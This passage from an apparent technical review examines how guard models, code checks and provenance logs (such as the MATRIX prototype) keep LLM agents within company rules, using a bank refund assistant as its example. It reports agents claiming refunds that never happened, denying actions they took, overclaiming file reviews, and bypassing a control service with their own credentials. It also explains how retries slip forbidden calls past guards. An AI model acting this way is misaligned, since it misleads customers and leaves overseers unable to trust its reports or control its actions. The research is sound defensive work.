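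| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 85% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% |

When the model reviewed its own answers, it rejected most of the wrong ones but also 35 percent of the correct ones. After one round of revision, accuracy was 58 percent with the same model as reviewer and 64 percent with gpt-oss-20b, a difference that could be chance. Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as approvals, and 16 percent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, which lowers its rejection rates for both wrong and correct answers. Huyut found no increase in over-refusals with a same-model reviewer, so the 35 percent rejection rate for correct answers may be specific to maths or to this model.

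Earlier decisions can also mislead a guard. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes guards that correctly approved a refund above a 200-dollar limit because a manager had approved it. They then approved a similar refund that no manager had approved, and some of their summaries said that a manager had approved both. Checking each refund in a fresh prompt would probably reduce this risk, though a guard sometimes needs the history.

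### Changing verdicts, delay and cost

A guard's verdict on the same case can change between runs. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) had a model classify 21 agent transcripts twice, and the two passes agreed on 86 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the question. When Huyut relabelled 311 bank conversations with a different random seed, at least 99.4 percent of the labels stayed the same. In both studies, the models labelled finished conversations, where a changed verdict does no immediate harm.

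Variation in a guard's verdicts is more dangerous when the agent can try again. If a guard misses 10 percent of forbidden calls and each verdict is independent, an agent that proposes the same forbidden refund three times will get it through at least once 27 percent of the time. The harness can prevent this by recording the blocked call and rejecting identical calls without running the guard again.

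The operator also has to decide what happens when a guard's reply is unreadable. In the test by Shang and colleagues, the call went ahead. For refunds, it would be safer to ask staff.

Every check takes time. Yu and colleagues rebuilt another team's checklist verifier to compare it with their NOMOS gate. The verifier increased the average time for an airline conversation by 74 percent, although it made only 347 checks in 250 conversations. The NOMOS gate, which is written in code, decides in microseconds.

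Smaller guards reduce the delay. According to *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), PolicyGuard-4B took 27 milliseconds per check, while the agent it guarded took almost 3 seconds per action. But it blocked only 72 percent of forbidden proposals in that test, and the agent completed just 16 percent of its tasks without a violation, up from 10 percent. Decision models are also cheap. In the JevAct experiments, Kev cost an estimated 0.17 cents per airline task and GPT-4.1 cost 2.3 cents in the same role, with similar results.

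### Code, a model or a person

| Rule at the bank | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at most 50 euros per conversation | Code | The payment records contain the total |
| Verify the customer's identity before a refund | Code | The trace shows whether the check succeeded |
| Waive a late fee only in cases of hardship | A model, with doubtful cases going to staff | The answer depends on the customer's story |
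| Never give investment advice | A model that reads each message, with a standard reply as a fallback | There are too many ways to phrase advice |
| Make an exception to the 50-euro limit | A person | The policy leaves this decision to staff |

Code should check any rule it can. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that agents without such checks broke code-enforceable rules in 20 to 78 percent of runs, depending on the test. The checks made these violations impossible, and agents completed at least as many tasks with them as without.

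Many rules need more than one kind of check. For the hardship rule, code can confirm that the fee exists, that it is a late-payment fee and that nobody has already waived it. The model then only has to check whether the customer has described hardship. If the customer must also prove hardship, a staff member may have to read the documents.

A person is the best checker when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, as long as such cases are rare. Staff who receive 67 referrals, of which 49 are harmless, may start approving them without reading closely. Reviewers should see the exact call and the relevant records instead of the agent's own description, since the agents in Huyut's bank sometimes denied actions they had just taken.

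## How can an agent show that it acted under the rule now in force?

An agent can show that it acted under the current rule only if the software around it records which version of the rule each decision relied on, and checks that this version is still in force before the action takes effect.

The right outcome alone is not proof. The bank's assistant may have refunded one 30-euro fee and referred the other to staff, as it should, but still have done any of the following:

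- It took the limit from a draft of next year's manual, which happens to give the same figure.
- It marked the identity check as complete without doing it, and the customer happened to be genuine.
- It approved the refund, the bank changed the limit, and the assistant paid without checking the new one.

### Right outcomes from a faulty process

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare, and scored the outcome and the process separately. In one banking task, a customer reports an error orally. Under US Regulation E, a bank that wants written confirmation must tell the customer so and give an address for it. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice.

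| Result | Runs (of 840) |
|---|---|
| Right outcome | 582 |
| Right outcome, but the process check failed | 466 |
| Right outcome, and the process check passed | 116 |

Of the runs that reached the right outcome, 80 percent failed the process check. In the banking tasks, agents reached the right outcome in 94 percent of runs but passed both checks in only 6 percent.

One missed requirement fails the whole run, however minor it is. Some requirements are company procedure rather than law, so a failed check doesn't establish that the agent broke the law. For example, 47 of the 466 runs broke a rule about the order of two steps in an insurance claim, but the regulations don't prescribe that order. A language model judged many of the requirements, and 329 of the 466 runs failed on its verdicts alone. An expert who reviewed 120 traces agreed with 95 percent of the judge's failing verdicts, so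 wrong verdicts probably explain only a small part of the result. But the researchers had used the same traces to refine the judge, and the reviewers were software engineers.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found the same kind of problem on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. With GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents, 27 to 78 percent of reported successes involved a fault in the process that the benchmark missed. These faults include unanswered questions and ignored preferences, so not all of these runs broke a company rule. When they counted only clean successes, no model had a pass^4 (success in all four runs) above 24 percent.

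### Unfinished work that the agent calls finished

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs of τ²-bench. In 36 percent of them, the agent claimed success in its last message. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database contained no such refund. (Huyut's agents more often made the opposite mistake and denied actions they had taken.) Advani identified these cases mainly from the wording of the last message, so some of the agents may have taken an action, but the wrong one.

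The share was 45 percent of failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but only 3 percent on telecom tasks. Advani suggests the telecom share is lower because the simulated customer can check the result independently, though a single field can't establish that.

Asking another model whether the agent succeeded didn't work well. Advani tried five models as judges with several prompts, and the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to rate an agent as successful when its closing message was confident.

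Agents also overstate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models up to five file-review tasks, all small enough to fit in the context window. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80 percent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The researchers found the gaps by comparing each report with the agent's tool results, which a harness could also do.

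### MATRIX: records of decisions, work and changes

*Provenance* is a record of which sources, rules and earlier steps an action came from. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, divides it into three kinds:

| Record | What it has to establish | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which rules and facts justified the action | Version 1 of the limit (50 euros) and no earlier refunds |
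| Execution | That the agent did the work | The payment system's confirmation of 30 euros |
| Change | What a new rule or fact affects | The pending refunds that relied on version 1 |

The decision record can be wrong even when the decision is right. Let G be the set of records that govern a case and C the set the agent cites. The citations are sound only if C ⊆ G, meaning the agent cites nothing irrelevant. If the decision depends on every record in G, the agent must also cite all of them (G ⊆ C).

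Salas built a prototype called MATRIX, a layer of ordinary software around a model that keeps all three records in one log. It works as follows:

1. MATRIX stores the current rules and facts with version numbers, and notes which facts are still unknown.
2. The model proposes a decision and names the records it relied on. If a required reference is missing, MATRIX sends the proposal back.
3. MATRIX issues tasks, each with a stated test of completion. For a referral, the test might be that the case appears in the staff queue.
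4. The agent does the work and returns a *receipt*, which contains its claim and the evidence for it.
5. A separate check compares the evidence with the test. If something is missing, the task stays open and MATRIX asks for the missing item. After a set number of failed attempts, the case goes to a person.
6. When a rule or fact changes, MATRIX follows the links from the old version to everything that relied on it. It marks that work as stale and issues new tasks.

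The log keeps every entry, so a failed receipt remains after a later one succeeds. FORGE uses similar links to block actions, while MATRIX uses them to work out what the agent must redo.

MATRIX can't detect whether the model chose the right rule. If the model picks a page about business accounts for a customer with a personal account, MATRIX will still accurately record which page the model picked.

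### A refund approved just before the limit falls

At 10:00, the assistant approves a refund of 30 euros under version 1 of the limit, 50 euros. At 10:01, before the money has moved, the bank lowers the limit to 20 euros in version 2. MATRIX marks the approval and the payment task as stale. The identity check remains valid because it didn't depend on the limit. The assistant must decide again under version 2, and refers the refund to staff.

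This still leaves a gap if the limit changes just as the payment goes out. A follow-up, *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026), gives a single service control over every action with outside effects. The agent submits a proposal that lists the versions of the information it used. The service compares them with the current versions and runs the current checks. If a relevant version has changed, the service rejects the proposal, and the agent starts again from current information. If everything passes, the service records the approval under a unique number, so a repeated request doesn't pay the customer twice.

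| When the limit falls | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|
| Before the service accepts it | The service rejects it, and the assistant decides again under the new limit |
| After the service accepts it, but before the money arrives | The payment continues, and any cancellation is a new decision |
| After the money arrives | The payment stands, and the log contains the limit that applied when the service accepted it |

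The bank would still have to decide whether the lower limit applies to customers already promised a refund. For this one rule, a gate that reads the current limit at payment would also be enough. Version links are more useful when one change affects many tasks over several days.

Agents often don't notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested agents that could lose permission for an action while they were still working. Without a notice, all five models usually went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. In a set of coding tasks, a service that checked only the code's version published all 12 changes whose approval had been withdrawn, while a service that also rechecked the approval published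 none.

Santos-Grueiro lists 17 security advisories for related faults, all since fixed, in three real agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in 5 it could still be used after the facts it was based on had changed, such as when someone rewrote an approved script.

In a local test of Salas's follow-up design, the service issued 18 commands, which produced 18 effects. When agents also had their own credentials for the outside system, they bypassed the service and caused eight more effects. Comparing the two systems' logs revealed all eight, but only after they had happened.

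### Same result, different records

Salas tested MATRIX on small invented cases, mostly with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The first study used 13 company records and ran each of five scenarios three times. Some records were traps, such as drafts and expired exceptions, and the prompt included an instruction to ignore them.

| Method | Expected action | Runs that cited a record that didn't govern | Model calls |
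|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 15 of 15 | 6 | 30 |
| MATRIX, only when the model flags a need for rules | 15 of 15 | 0 | 36 |
| MATRIX every time | 15 of 15 | 2 | 41 |

All three methods would score perfectly on a test of outcomes alone. The six bad citations came from plain retrieval, in two scenarios where no record governed the case. Similarly, a bank's assistant might give a sensible answer but cite a page about a different product.

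The result doesn't show that the versioned records prevented the errors. MATRIX also used an extra model call to decide which records applied, and plain retrieval with the same extra call might have done as well. In one of the two scenarios, the model didn't flag a harmless change to the look of an internal tool, so the flag-based version of MATRIX never searched for records. This accounts for three of the six errors it avoided.

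The second study was about approving a new supplier. The agent had six tasks, and one of them, a data-processing agreement, lacked the required evidence. The versions with and without MATRIX started from the same plan, which the model had reviewed and corrected. In all three runs, the version without MATRIX declared the work complete, while MATRIX kept the task open. In a second version of the case, MATRIX requested the missing evidence, received a countersigned agreement and then closed the work.

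The difference is largely built in, because the comparison system was designed to accept its own claims. The comparison does show that a model can review its plan well and still close work without evidence. The check can also have gaps. In a later test on a separate part of MATRIX, two of three deceptive runs closed wrongly because the model's revised answer bypassed the last check. Salas has since fixed this.

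In the third study, a privacy rule changed after the agent had finished all six tasks, and only one task depended on it. MATRIX repeated only that task, making 3 repeats over three runs. The comparison system had no dependency links and repeated all six tasks each time, making 18 repeats. Both systems ended with up-to-date work. Salas supplied the links and announced the change, so the study doesn't show whether MATRIX would work with incomplete links. A missing link would leave outdated work in place, and too many links would cause unnecessary repeats.

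Such records can also help after compaction. In another test, a history containing two corrections was too long for the prompt. With the relevant MATRIX records, a model recovered the second correction in all 40 runs under each of three settings. With a summary instead, it recovered the correction in 1, 7 and 0 runs. The same records rewritten as ordinary prose worked equally well, so the benefit came from their content, not their format. Records don't always have an advantage over a summary, since in a later study the summary kept the current rule in all three runs.

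### A completeness rule that blocked every complete case

MATRIX can also withhold a decision when a required kind of source is missing. For example, a bank might require both a fee policy and an account record before any refund decision. Salas first tested such rules on cases written for the same project. In 12 runs with a required source missing, Phi-4 never proposed passing the case to a person, but MATRIX did so every time. In 120 runs with complete sources, MATRIX never intervened. However, Salas added those 120 runs after seeing the first result, and they repeated only 12 rules.

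In the next study, separate AI agents, rather than the rule's author, assembled 30 packets of documents. Other agents, which hadn't seen the rule, judged whether each packet was complete.

| Packets | Number | Blocked by MATRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 23 | 23 |
| Complete | 7 | 7 |

The rule blocked every packet, complete or incomplete. Its accuracy was 77 percent because 77 percent of the packets were incomplete. The code worked as written, but its definition of "complete" didn't fit documents from other sources.

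Salas then tried to repair the rule by normalising the meaning of the documents, and tested the revised rule on 40 packets, half of them complete. It again blocked all 20 incomplete packets but passed only 3 of the 20 complete ones. This wasn't a fresh test either, because Salas had already seen the original packets.

For a bank, a rule like this would send almost every legitimate refund to staff. The earlier perfect score didn't reveal this problem because the same person had written the rule and the cases. Salas treats the failure as decisive and doesn't use the comparisons planned to follow it. Even this test had no human reviewers, and the AI reviewers agreed with each other on only 26 of the 30 packets. All the MATRIX studies have a single author and use synthetic cases, and none measures how much work the system would create for staff.

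### What EU law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). For remote biometric identification, the minimum record includes the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

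These duties start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date for the Annex III uses as 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline.

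The bank's refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use, so an agent that assessed loan applications might well count as high-risk.

Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a log to record which version of a company rule was behind each decision, or to include independent evidence that the agent finished its work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, handovers and oversight. A log of tool calls would show that the bank's assistant paid 30 euros at 10:02. To show that the payment was allowed, the bank would also need the limit in force then and the total it had already refunded.
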